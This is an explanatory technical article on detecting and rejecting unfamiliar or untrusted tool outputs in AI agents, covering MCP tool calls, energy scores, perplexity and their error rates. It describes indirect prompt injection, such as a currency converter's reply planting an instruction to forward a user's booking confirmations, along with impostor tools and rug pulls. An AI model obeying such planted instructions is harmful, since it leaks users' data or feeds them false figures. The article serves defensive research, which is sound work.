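# Out-of-distribution rejection of untrusted tool outputs and data sources in AI agents

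## How an agent meets a tool or data source it was not configured for

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can answer questions and also take actions, such as looking things up, sending messages and changing files. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Much of what it receives is text that neither its developer nor its user wrote, and some comes from sources that neither of them chose. Out-of-distribution rejection is one way to decide whether the agent should use such text. A scoring program measures how much the text differs from inputs the agent already accepts, and the agent rejects text that scores too high.

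In machine learning, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the same distribution as a set of reference inputs, and in-distribution if it does. No established method for agents is called OOD rejection. The idea combines OOD detection, which researchers have tested mostly on images and on text such as chat prompts, with research on agent security. Results from one field may not hold in the other.

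### How a tool call works

A developer might give a travel assistant a calendar, an e-mail tool and a currency converter. These are part of the assistant's configuration, which is the set of tools, data sources and permissions that a developer or user sets up for an agent in advance. A user then asks whether a guesthouse in Tbilisi that charges 540 Georgian lari fits a budget of 220 dollars. The configured converter does not handle the lari, so the assistant searches a public registry of tools and finds another converter that does. This second converter is an unconfigured source, meaning a tool or data source that is not in the agent's configuration.

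Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside software. When its maintainers released the July 2026 version, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Model Context Protocol overview describes three components: the host, which is the application; the client, a connector inside the host; and the server, a service that offers tools or data. Third parties run many of the servers.

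A call begins when the client asks a server for its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the tool's arguments. The client adds these to the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes. If a tool looks useful, the model writes a call with the tool's name and arguments, here an amount and two currency codes. The client sends the call to the server, which runs its own code and returns a result. In the worked examples of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the result is mostly a short piece of text. For the guesthouse, it might read "540 GEL = 200.00 USD". The client adds that line to the context, and the model continues from there.

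*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a single tool call as a tuple ⟨d, x, y, τ⟩, where d is the tool's metadata (name, description, schema), x the arguments, y the output that the client receives, and τ the record of what the server's code did while it ran, such as files it opened or other services it contacted. The agent's next state is a function of its current state, its latest observation and this tuple. When one developer writes both the agent and its tools, that developer can vouch for d, y and τ. With a third-party server, somebody else supplies d and y, and the protocol does not show τ to the client unless someone sets up separate auditing. A score on tool outputs uses only y, so it cannot detect a currency converter that returns the right rate while copying the user's files.

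The converter's reply, y, becomes a risk when the client appends it to the model's input. A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so the developer's instructions, the user's question and the converter's reply all appear in the same sequence. Special markers show where each part begins, but these markers are also tokens, and the model gives them weight because it learned to in training. The architecture does not prevent the model from following an instruction in the reply.

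In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) explain the failure of filters mainly by this blurring of instructions and data. They also argue from Rice's theorem, a classic result on what algorithms cannot decide, that no filter can determine for every agent and every input whether the input will turn the agent from its intended behaviour. The argument holds for idealised agents with unlimited time and memory, which limits what it shows about real agents, since they stop after a bounded number of steps. An imperfect filter with known error rates could also still be well worth having.

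### New tools, changed tools and relayed content

The assistant knows the second converter only by its description, which anyone can copy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study such impostors in *ProbeID*. If k impostors carry the same description as the genuine tool, a program that chooses by description picks the genuine one with probability 1/(k+1), or one time in nine when there are eight impostors.

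The official MCP registry offers little protection against this. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not function, but they leave up servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities. They advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Publishers must prove that they own the name they publish under, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, but the registry leaves security scanning of the code to others. The assistant can therefore use the registry to learn who published the converter, but not to check what it does.

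A configured tool can also change after the developer has approved it. MCP servers can notify clients when their list of tools changes, but a currency converter that starts returning different numbers under the same name and description does not change the list, so this notification would not reveal the change. Chen and colleagues sent recorded queries to 59 tools on 16 published servers, eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven of the tools gave responses that differed from the recorded ones even though their version number had not changed, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. The sample is small, and a changed response need not be an attack, since a currency converter's answers should change with exchange rates. Security researchers call the malicious variant a rug pull, in which the operator behaves well until users have approved the tool and then changes what it does. Detecting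 a rug pull requires checking the tool's behaviour, for example by replaying old queries.

The e-mail tool presents a different problem because it can pass text written by strangers to the model even when the tool itself has not changed. It can deliver both the guesthouse's confirmation and a fraudster's imitation of it. Web browsers and document search can also return text written by strangers. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read e-mail, which can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on the text it has just read.

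A list of approved tools would keep out the second converter, but it would not stop a rug pull or a hostile e-mail, since both come through approved tools. Much of the appeal of an OOD score is that it applies to the text itself, whichever tool delivered it. But it can only detect what is visible in the text, so it may miss a well-made fake booking confirmation, or a wrong rate from the configured converter that looks just like yesterday's correct one.

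### What can go wrong

The second converter's reply might include, after the rate, an instruction to forward the user's latest booking confirmations to some address. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone tries to make an agent act against its user's wishes by planting instructions in content it reads. The reply might instead contain only a rate, which might be false because the operator profits from the error. Or the operator might be honest but the code faulty, so that the converter multiplies where it should divide and prices the guesthouse at 1,458 dollars.

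Agents without a dedicated defence have done badly against hostile servers in tests. Zhou and colleagues tested six language models against 76 malicious MCP servers using six attack methods, and the unprotected agents withstood about 10% of the attacks on average. None withstood any rug pulls. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to how today's best agents would perform. Attacks of this general kind have also occurred outside tests. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, reports that deployments of MCP and agents have leaked data and that researchers have filed several critical vulnerabilities.

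False data is harder to notice than a leak. Chen and colleagues gave an agent 16 tasks in which some tools had undergone a rug pull. With no check on the tools' behaviour, the altered responses tainted 15 of the tasks. The usual measure of task success did not reflect the harm. That sort of measure would count a travel assistant's well-formed answer as a success even if it quoted the wrong price.

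### Published rules on trusting tool outputs

Under the Model Context Protocol's rules for tools, servers must sanitise their outputs. Clients should validate results before passing them to the model, and must treat a tool's annotations (the server's own notes on how the tool behaves) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A human should always be able to deny a call. According to the protocol's overview, hosts must also obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce such principles.

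Two of these rules offer less protection than they appear to in the case of the second converter. One leaves sanitising to the server, whose honesty is in question. The other calls for validation, but the form the rules spell out is checking structured results against a schema that the server itself declared. A schema can require the exchange rate to be a number, but a false rate would also meet that requirement.

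OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. It sets out a chain of command that gives every instruction an authority level, so that the model can tell what to do when OpenAI, a developer and a user ask for different things. The first version, from May 2024, placed tools at the bottom of this chain. It had models assume by default that tool outputs contain untrusted data and treat any instructions inside them as information. Mowshowitz quotes this passage with approval in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version has models ignore instructions from untrusted data by default.

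The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that it includes an updated chain of command. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new document with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The rule on tool outputs has therefore probably survived in substance, if not in wording.

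Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should likewise treat instructions inside tool results, documents and search results as information, not as commands. It should also judge how reliable a source is. Claude may rely on a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, but should be more sceptical of a low-quality website.

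Both companies' written rules directly address planted instructions. A model that followed them fully would treat "540 GEL = 200.00 USD" as information, but it would still need to find out whether the information was correct. Anthropic's remark about well-established tools comes closest to addressing this problem, but it relies on a tool's reputation, and a converter that appeared in the registry last week has none.

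### The decision and its errors

After receiving the reply, the assistant has four options. It can accept the reply and let the model use it. It can reject the reply and tell the user that it has no rate for the lari. It can set the reply aside, storing it outside the model's context while continuing any work that doesn't depend on it. Or it can ask the user.

Shi and colleagues propose a formula for a similar choice, though theirs concerns the agent's next action and not a single piece of text. They rate the system's trust in the agent's beliefs (T_B) and in its intentions (T_I), rate the damage that the action could do (R), and compute the ratio

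SMR = (T_B × T_I) / R,

where SMR stands for safety margin ratio. Above an upper threshold the agent proceeds, below a lower one the system blocks the action, and in between the user decides. Because risk is the divisor, the same doubtful exchange rate could be good enough for a rough answer about the budget and not good enough for paying a deposit. The formula leaves open where the number for trust comes from. An OOD score is one candidate, and whether it is a good one depends on how closely unfamiliarity tracks untrustworthiness.

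An OOD score is a number designed to be higher the less an input resembles the reference inputs. The energy score, which a program calculates from a classifier's raw outputs, is one example. The threshold is the score above which the agent rejects an input. Mistakes can enter at two points, in the score's verdict on familiarity and in the agent's final choice, and they need separate names:

- A false alarm is an in-distribution input that the score marks as OOD.
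- A false rejection is a harmless and correct input that the agent refuses to use, whether familiar or new.
- A false acceptance is a harmful or wrong input that the agent uses.

Suppose that the reference inputs are several thousand ordinary replies from the configured converter.

| Reply | Correct verdict of the score | Error if the agent refuses it | Error if the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
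| Configured converter, usual format, right rate | in-distribution | false rejection | none |
| Configured converter, usual format, wrong rate | in-distribution | none | false acceptance |
| Second converter, new format, right rate | OOD | false rejection | none |
| Second converter, new format, planted instruction | OOD | none | false acceptance |

When the second converter returns the right rate in an unfamiliar format, marking the reply as out of distribution (OOD) is correct. But if the agent refuses the reply for that reason, the refusal is a false rejection, because the user loses a correct answer. A detector could raise no false alarms and still cause a false rejection every time a good new source appeared. Tests that report only false alarms do not measure these rejections.

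Researchers usually summarise a detector with one or both of two figures. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector scores 1 and chance gives 0.5. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold, but an agent has to use a particular threshold and can do badly at it despite a high AUROC. The meaning of an AUROC also depends on which examples count as positive. These are normally the unfamiliar inputs in OOD research and the harmful ones in research on attacks. A score with an AUROC of 0.98 at telling the second converter's replies from the first's might be no better than chance at telling wrong rates from right ones.

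FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. The literature uses the term in two senses. Papers on OOD detection commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs it accepts. Papers on harmful inputs may set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of the harmful ones, and FPR95 is then the share of safe inputs it flags.

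A lower FPR95 is better in both senses, but the errors it measures differ. In the OOD sense, an FPR95 of 20% means the agent accepts 20 of every 100 unfamiliar replies and rejects 5 of every 100 familiar ones. In the harmful-input sense, it means the detector flags 20 of every 100 safe replies and misses 5 of every 100 harmful ones. Only the harmful-input figure is directly relevant to false rejection, and only if the safe inputs in the test included some from new sources.

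## How the energy score is computed and what it measures

AUROC and FPR95 can summarise any OOD score, including the energy score. The energy score became popular partly because it can be computed from a classifier that a developer may already have trained for another purpose. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for image classifiers, and *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes it as widely used.

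For the travel assistant, the classifier could be a small network that assigns each reply to one of three known sources: the converter, the e-mail tool or the calendar. The developer would train it on replies the assistant has already accepted. The energy score is computed from the scores the network gives the three sources before it picks one. The pick itself is of little interest, since the assistant already knows which tool it called.

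### From logits to energy

For each class, a classifier outputs a logit, a real number that is higher the more strongly the network favours that class. Write f_i(x) for the logit of class i on input x. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)/T) / Σ_i exp(f_i(x)/T)

The temperature T is a positive number, usually 1. Larger values make the probabilities more even.

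Energy-based models, an older family, start from a different place. They give every pair of an input and a label an energy E(x, y), which is low when the two go well together, and define the pair's probability as

p(x, y) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / Z

Here Z is the total of exp(−E/T) over all possible inputs and labels, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that every softmax classifier already fits this form. If E(x, y) = −f_y(x), the probability of a label given an input comes out exactly as the softmax formula has it. Adding up over the labels then gives a probability density for the input alone:

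p(x) = Σ_i exp(f_i(x)/T) / Z

The energy score E(x) is the number that makes exp(−E(x)/T) equal to the sum on top:

E(x) = −T log Σ_i exp(f_i(x)/T)

The log of the density is log p(x) = −E(x)/T − log Z. Nobody can compute Z in practice, because that would mean running the classifier on every possible image or text. But Z is the same for all inputs, so it doesn't affect which of two inputs has the lower density. Liu and colleagues conclude that the negative energy is "linearly aligned with the log likelihood function".

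As the temperature T approaches zero, E(x) approaches the negative of the largest logit. As T grows very large, the score ranks inputs by their average logit. Liu and colleagues recommend leaving T at 1 because detection got worse when they raised it from 1 to 1,000.

### Why softmax confidence can hide unfamiliarity

Before 2020 the usual baseline was softmax confidence, the probability of the top class, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed in 2016. A detector of this kind rejects inputs whose top probability is low. Three invented replies show how it differs from energy at T = 1:

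| Reply | Logits (converter, e-mail, calendar) | Top softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: configured converter, usual format | 6, 1, 0 | 0.991 | −6.01 |
| B: second converter, new format | 2, −3, −4 | 0.991 | −2.01 |
| C: ordinary e-mail quoting a price and a date | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.506 | −2.68 |

For reply A, the exponentials of the logits are 403.43, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 407.15, whose logarithm is 6.01, so the energy is −6.01. The top probability is 403.43/407.15, or 0.991.

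Each of B's logits is 4 lower than A's. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so B gets the same 0.991. Its energy is 4 higher, which means that the density implied by the classifier is e⁴, or about 55 times, lower for B than for A. A general identity at T = 1 explains what softmax confidence leaves out:

log max_y p(y | x) = E(x) + max_i f_i(x)

For A this is −6.01 + 6, and for B it is −2.01 + 2. Both equal −0.01, the logarithm of 0.991. A familiar input tends to have a low energy and a high top logit, and the two largely cancel in softmax confidence. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a classifier of everyday objects and animals. An ordinary test image had a softmax confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19. A photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of the classifier's classes, had a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. *Disentangling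 Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) derives the same identity for text, for detecting user requests that fit none of the purposes a system knows.

Reply C is familiar but ambiguous, since e-mails about bookings often contain prices and dates. Softmax confidence ranks it as the most suspicious reply, whereas energy ranks B first. With three classes, the energy is between the negative of the top logit and 1.10 (log 3) below that. If the top logit stays the same, ambiguity therefore lowers the energy slightly, which makes a reply look less suspicious, whereas under softmax confidence ambiguity makes it look more suspicious.

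Energy gives a slightly better order here. A threshold of −2.3 would reject B and accept C, but a threshold of −3 would also reject the ordinary e-mail. Rejecting B is still a false rejection if its exchange rate is right.

### Why ordinary training does not make energy a density

The same numbers show the main weakness in the theory. Classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for one input is −log p(correct class | x). If A and B both come from converters, the loss is 0.009 for each. Adding 4 to all of B's logits would make them equal to A's without changing the loss.

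More generally, adding any function c(x) to every logit of input x leaves the class probabilities unchanged but changes the energy from E(x) to E(x) − c(x). For example, a second classifier could subtract 4 from A's logits and add 4 to B's. It would have the same accuracy and training loss as the first, so ordinary training would not favour either, but its energy score would rank the new converter's reply as the familiar one.

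Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) state in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can move the energy without limit in either direction. Grathwohl and colleagues noticed this freedom and used it to train a density. Because the logits can shift this way, the claim about linear alignment holds only for the density that the classifier's own logits define, which need not resemble the one that produced the training data.

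In the published reviews of *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (NeurIPS 2020), a reviewer suggested trying normalised log-probabilities in place of logits. That would not work, because the probabilities add up to one and the energy would be −log 1 = 0 for every input. For the same reason, an agent developer cannot recover the energy if a provider returns log-probabilities but not logits.

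The score probably works because real networks compute logits from learned features rather than adding arbitrary constants, and an input that lacks those features tends to get small logits. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which builds detectors for unfamiliar objects and activities in images, relies on this tendency and credits Dietterich and Guyer with showing that logits can serve as measures of familiarity. The tendency can fail for a particular network or kind of input.

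One comparison suggests that the energy score's success owes little to density. Grathwohl and colleagues used a computationally heavy sampling procedure to train a classifier so that its energy would approximate a true density. With CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, as the familiar data and images of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the density score reached an AUROC of 0.67. Softmax confidence from the same network reached 0.89, and the energy of an ordinary classifier reached 0.91 in tests by Liu and colleagues. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked how the two energy-based scores could perform so differently when in theory they differ only by a constant. The comparison is not clean, because the networks were different and the density training was approximate, but training for density should have helped if energy worked because it measured density.

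Yang and colleagues tried to limit the shifts directly in graphs, where the inputs are linked nodes. They built on an earlier method that averages each node's energy with its neighbours', adding two training penalties that keep the size and the sum of the logits similar across nodes. On Cora, a network of papers linked by citations, the share of unfamiliar nodes accepted at the usual threshold fell from 73% to 26% when the unfamiliar nodes came from altered links. Extreme energies are unusually harmful when averaged over neighbours, so the penalties might help less when scoring separate tool outputs.

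### Fine-tuning with energy margins

Liu and colleagues also had a way to control the energy, which is to train it. They take a finished classifier and continue training on two sets of inputs: familiar ones with labels, and example outliers without labels. The loss is

L = mean over familiar inputs of [−log p(y | x)] + λ L_energy

L_energy = mean over familiar inputs of [max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + mean over outliers of [max(0, m_out − E(x))²]

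The first term of L keeps the classifier accurate. The energy term penalises familiar inputs with energies above the lower margin, m_in, and outliers with energies below the higher margin, m_out. The weight λ was 0.1 in the experiments.

Suppose m_in is −7 and m_out is −1, A is a familiar input, and B is an outlier. A's energy of −6.01 is 0.99 too high, for a penalty of 0.98. B's energy of −2.01 is 1.01 too low, for a penalty of 1.02. Raising all of A's logits by about 1 and lowering all of B's by about 1 would remove both penalties without changing any class probability. Fine-tuning can therefore work, in principle, without reducing accuracy, because it uses the same freedom to shift all logits together that undermines the untuned score.

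Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used this fact to work out what the fine-tuned energy measures. For a classifier that minimises the loss perfectly, they proved that

E(x) = m_out − p(in | x) × (m_out − m_in)

where p(in | x) is the probability that x came from the familiar set and not from the example outliers. In the example above, an input equally likely to come from either set would get an energy of −4. The fine-tuned score therefore ranks inputs exactly as an ideal two-way classifier would if a developer trained it to separate familiar inputs from those outliers. This answers the objection about arbitrary shifts, but the answer depends on which outliers the developer collected.

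It is hard to choose training outliers for tool outputs. If the outliers are replies from other currency converters, the network will learn to reject other converters, including trustworthy ones. If they are replies with planted instructions, the network will learn to detect those attacks, but a reply that only gives a false exchange rate may still get a low energy. Random web text would be easy to gather but might teach the network little about how converters differ.

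In 2020, one of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether it was realistic to assume that outliers would be available. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), working with images, report in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that collected outliers often differ from the unfamiliar inputs that turn up later, and tend to include some familiar inputs by mistake. The researchers instead make substitutes by transforming familiar images, for instance by rotating them or reducing them to outlines, and train the network to give these a higher energy. An agent's developers could similarly garble or rearrange accepted replies. That might help to catch broken output, but a well-formed reply from a new converter would be unfamiliar without being garbled.

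### Results on images and text

Liu and colleagues tested their scores on image classifiers, using CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) as the familiar data and averaging the results over six sets of unfamiliar images. The table below includes outlier exposure, an earlier method that trains the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly across classes when given example outliers. The figures are FPR95 in the OOD sense, so a lower figure means that fewer unfamiliar images are accepted.

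| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| Energy, no fine-tuning | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Energy, fine-tuned | 3.3% | 47.6% |

The untuned energy score brought a large gain at this threshold, but average AUROC on CIFAR-10, which measures performance across all thresholds, rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. AUROC fell on two of the six sets, textures and house numbers. With 100 classes, the untuned score still let through almost three-quarters of the unfamiliar images.

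The fine-tuned results looked better, but they depended on which outliers were used in training. Liu and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR's photographs, with the CIFAR images removed. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with outliers from OpenImages. Fine-tuned energy then separated CIFAR-10 from most other test sets almost perfectly. Against CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much like those in CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of only 0.769, while the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier reached 0.896. Liu and colleagues had reported 0.94 for the same pair with their own outliers. Other details of training differed too, but fine-tuning evidently can make a detector worse on inputs close to the familiar ones, such as a second converter in an agent's case.

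Energy has generally performed less well in later tests on larger image sets. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Scores computed from logits, including energy, accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average at the usual threshold. Li and colleagues also note that plain softmax confidence remains highly competitive on newer benchmarks, so energy's clear lead in 2020 has not held up everywhere.

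Their explanation is that a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has whatever feature separates the two. They argue that scores based on logits measure uncertainty about the label, not uncertainty about where the input came from. This is somewhat too strong for energy, since replies A and B have identical label probabilities and very different energies. But the point about features does apply to energy. If currency codes are enough to pick out the converter's replies, a reply with currency codes and a planted instruction may get a high converter logit and a low energy.

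Li and colleagues also ran a test on text that is closer to the travel assistant's case. They used BART, a language model, to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96% of the time on familiar data. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the uncertainty-based scores accepted more than 95% of pairs from SNLI, an unfamiliar dataset, and more than 92% from another. Rejecting one pair in twenty at random would have worked about as well. SNLI poses the same task with sentences from a different source, so a user might well want the classifier to accept them. But the result is discouraging for using energy to detect a change of source in text.

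Adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong, are a separate problem. *Energy-Shaped Manifold Projections Enable Adversarial Detection*, from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, adds a small trainable component to an image classifier and uses the squared length of its output as the energy. Training pushed this energy up for adversarial images and down for clean ones. The detector caught images made with two standard attack methods, even though the attacks still fooled the classifier. But it rejected few unrelated images, so the energy separated the inputs that training had contrasted without becoming a general measure of unfamiliarity. This fits the theorem of Bitterwolf and colleagues, although their proof covers a different loss. The results also provide little evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who knows about it and designs inputs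 to get past it.

### Three ways to get an energy for a tool output

No published work appears to have tested an energy score on the outputs of agents' tools. A developer trying this would have to choose what to compute the energy from, and that choice changes what the score measures.

The source classifier in the worked example follows the 2020 method most directly. Its energy measures how strongly a reply shows the features that separate the known sources from each other. One advantage is that the reference inputs are the agent's own accepted replies. But training does not require the network to represent whether an exchange rate is correct, so replies of "540 GEL = 200.00 USD" and "540 GEL = 1,458.00 USD" could get almost the same logits.

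The energy score can also be computed from a language model by treating the tokens in its vocabulary as classes. At each position in a text, the model outputs one logit for every token. These logits give the negative logit of the token that actually came next and the energy over the whole vocabulary, −log Σ exp(logit). Subtracting the energy from the negative logit gives a third quantity, the negative log-likelihood, which is the usual measure of how surprising the token was. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 6, 1 and 0, and the first came next, the negative logit would be −6, the energy −6.01 and the negative log-likelihood 0.01. The energy at a given position depends only on the text before it, so an odd token affects the energy only from the next position on.

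Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, compared the first and third of these on a task other than detecting unfamiliar text. They gave seven language models the background of 1,323 scientific papers and used each model's scores to pick each paper's real hypothesis out of 16. Averaged over the models, both scores were right about 33% of the time, against 6% for guessing. The results for raw logits varied much more between models. Using raw logits instead of likelihood raised the success rate of Llama 3.2 1B from 32% to 53% but cut that of Gemma 2 2B from 35% to 14%. All seven models ranked the right hypothesis first for 167 papers by likelihood, but for only 3 by raw logits. Rajwal and colleagues suspect that Gemma 2 did badly because its design caps the size of its logits. The constant shift may also play a part, since next-token training, like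 classifier training, doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. A threshold on raw logits would therefore need retesting whenever the agent's model changed.

Each of these token scores measures how well a reply fits the language model's training text and the context so far, not how well it fits the replies the agent has accepted. A common type of web page could have a low score even if the agent had never used one. Averaging over a long reply also dilutes the effect of a short planted instruction. If 20 tokens out of 1,000 each score 5 points higher than the rest, the average rises by only 0.1.

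LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, computed energy from a different language-model output. A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single logit, which is higher for answers that people are likely to rate better. They treated the logits of two answers as the logits of two classes and used the resulting energy to distinguish English text from its French, Spanish and German translations. The AUROC was 0.77 when both prompt and answers were in the other language and 0.63 when only the prompt was. These results are weak for such an obvious change. The score also depends on the quality of the answers as well as their familiarity, so two poor answers in plain English would have high energy too.

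The third option is to train a function that takes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, and returns a single energy. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) describes one variant in which an extra layer on top of a text encoder outputs the energy directly, and another that computes it from the class logits as before. Training contrasts real text with samples from a noise distribution. For images, *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) trains a generator that outputs one energy per picture and tests that energy as an OOD score. A learned scalar avoids the constant shift because the training acts on the energy itself. What it measures depends on the examples contrasted in training, so the developer again has to choose the outliers.

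Some recent work computes energies from a language model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and finds that energy detects out-of-distribution text better than entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its predictions. But the out-of-distribution texts included ordinary sentences with typing errors in most of their words, and an attacker has no reason to put such errors in a tool's output.

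*Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (2026) addresses a problem closer to the one agents face. It looks for disturbances in the energy of a model's hidden states to detect when conflicting instructions have distorted a response. An instruction planted in a tool's output creates roughly this kind of conflict. However, the method checks completed responses, so in an agent it could raise an alarm only after the tool's output had entered the context and the model had acted on it.

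## Scores based on likelihood, distance and typicality

A developer who has no suitable classifier, or does not want to choose training outliers, can instead compute an OOD score from the probability that a language model gives to a reply. Other scores use the position of the reply's embedding among the embeddings of replies the agent has already accepted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey mostly about images, sorts detection methods by whether they require retraining the underlying model. The four scores below require no retraining, so they suit developers who rent a model from a provider.

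| Score | Formula for a reply x | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average negative log-likelihood, L(x) | −(1/n) Σ log p(token given the tokens before it) | A language model that returns log-probabilities for a given text |
| Mahalanobis distance | √((z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)) | An embedding model, and the mean and covariance of accepted replies |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance from z to the k-th closest accepted reply | An embedding model, and the stored embeddings of accepted replies |
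| Typicality | Absolute difference between L(x) and H | The same language model, and its average score on accepted replies |

Here n is the number of tokens, z is the reply's embedding, μ and S are the mean and covariance matrix of the accepted embeddings, and H is the average of L over accepted replies.

### Perplexity

Suppose a language model gives the four tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.11, 1.61 and 0.11, and the average of these, L(x), is 0.63. Perplexity is the exponential of L(x), here 1.9. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would have to choose among at each step for the text to be as hard to predict.

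Some providers return log-probabilities only for text that the model writes, not for text that it reads. Developers who use these providers have to score replies with a separate open model. They also have to train that model on accepted replies if the score is to reflect the replies the agent has received.

Perplexity also conflates unfamiliarity with unpredictability. A booking reference such as K7QX92 is random by design, so it raises the perplexity of a genuine confirmation. A web page that repeats one sentence fifty times has very low perplexity, even if the agent has never accepted anything like it.

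### Why unfamiliar inputs can get a high likelihood

Generative models can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like their training data, contrary to what researchers had widely expected. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, on the everyday objects and animals of CIFAR-10, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the average negative base-2 log-likelihood of a single colour value, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher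 likelihood to CIFAR-10 pictures.

A short identity shows how this can happen. If inputs come from a source q and the model's distribution is p, then

average of L = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) is how unpredictable the source's outputs are even under a perfect model of that source. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is the increase in expected negative log-likelihood from using p in place of q, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Unfamiliarity raises the divergence, but a source with very regular outputs has low entropy, so the sum of the two can still fall below the average for familiar inputs.

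If a model correctly describes a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the coin's sequences have an average negative log-likelihood of 0.325 nats per flip, which is the coin's entropy. A second coin that always lands heads has zero entropy and a divergence of 0.105 from the model, so its sequences score only 0.105 and look more familiar than the first coin's. In 100 flips, all heads is the most likely single sequence under the model, about 3.5 billion times likelier than any particular sequence with ten tails. The first coin produces it only about once in 38,000 attempts, because the probability is spread over many other sequences, including some 17 trillion with exactly ten tails.

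The second currency converter could benefit in the same way if it answers every request in one short format, because a language model might give those replies a higher probability than the configured converter's longer ones.

Researchers still dispute whether this fully explains the house numbers. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood, and proposes correcting the score with an estimate of complexity. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also describes the failure as most common when the new data is "simpler" than the training set. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that such failures need not mean the model's density is wrong. *Resultant* (2024) notes that other researchers reject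 explanations of this kind and blame errors in the learned density, and it treats the cause as unresolved. The coin example shows that even a perfect model can produce the effect, but it doesn't establish that this happened with the pictures.

### Typicality

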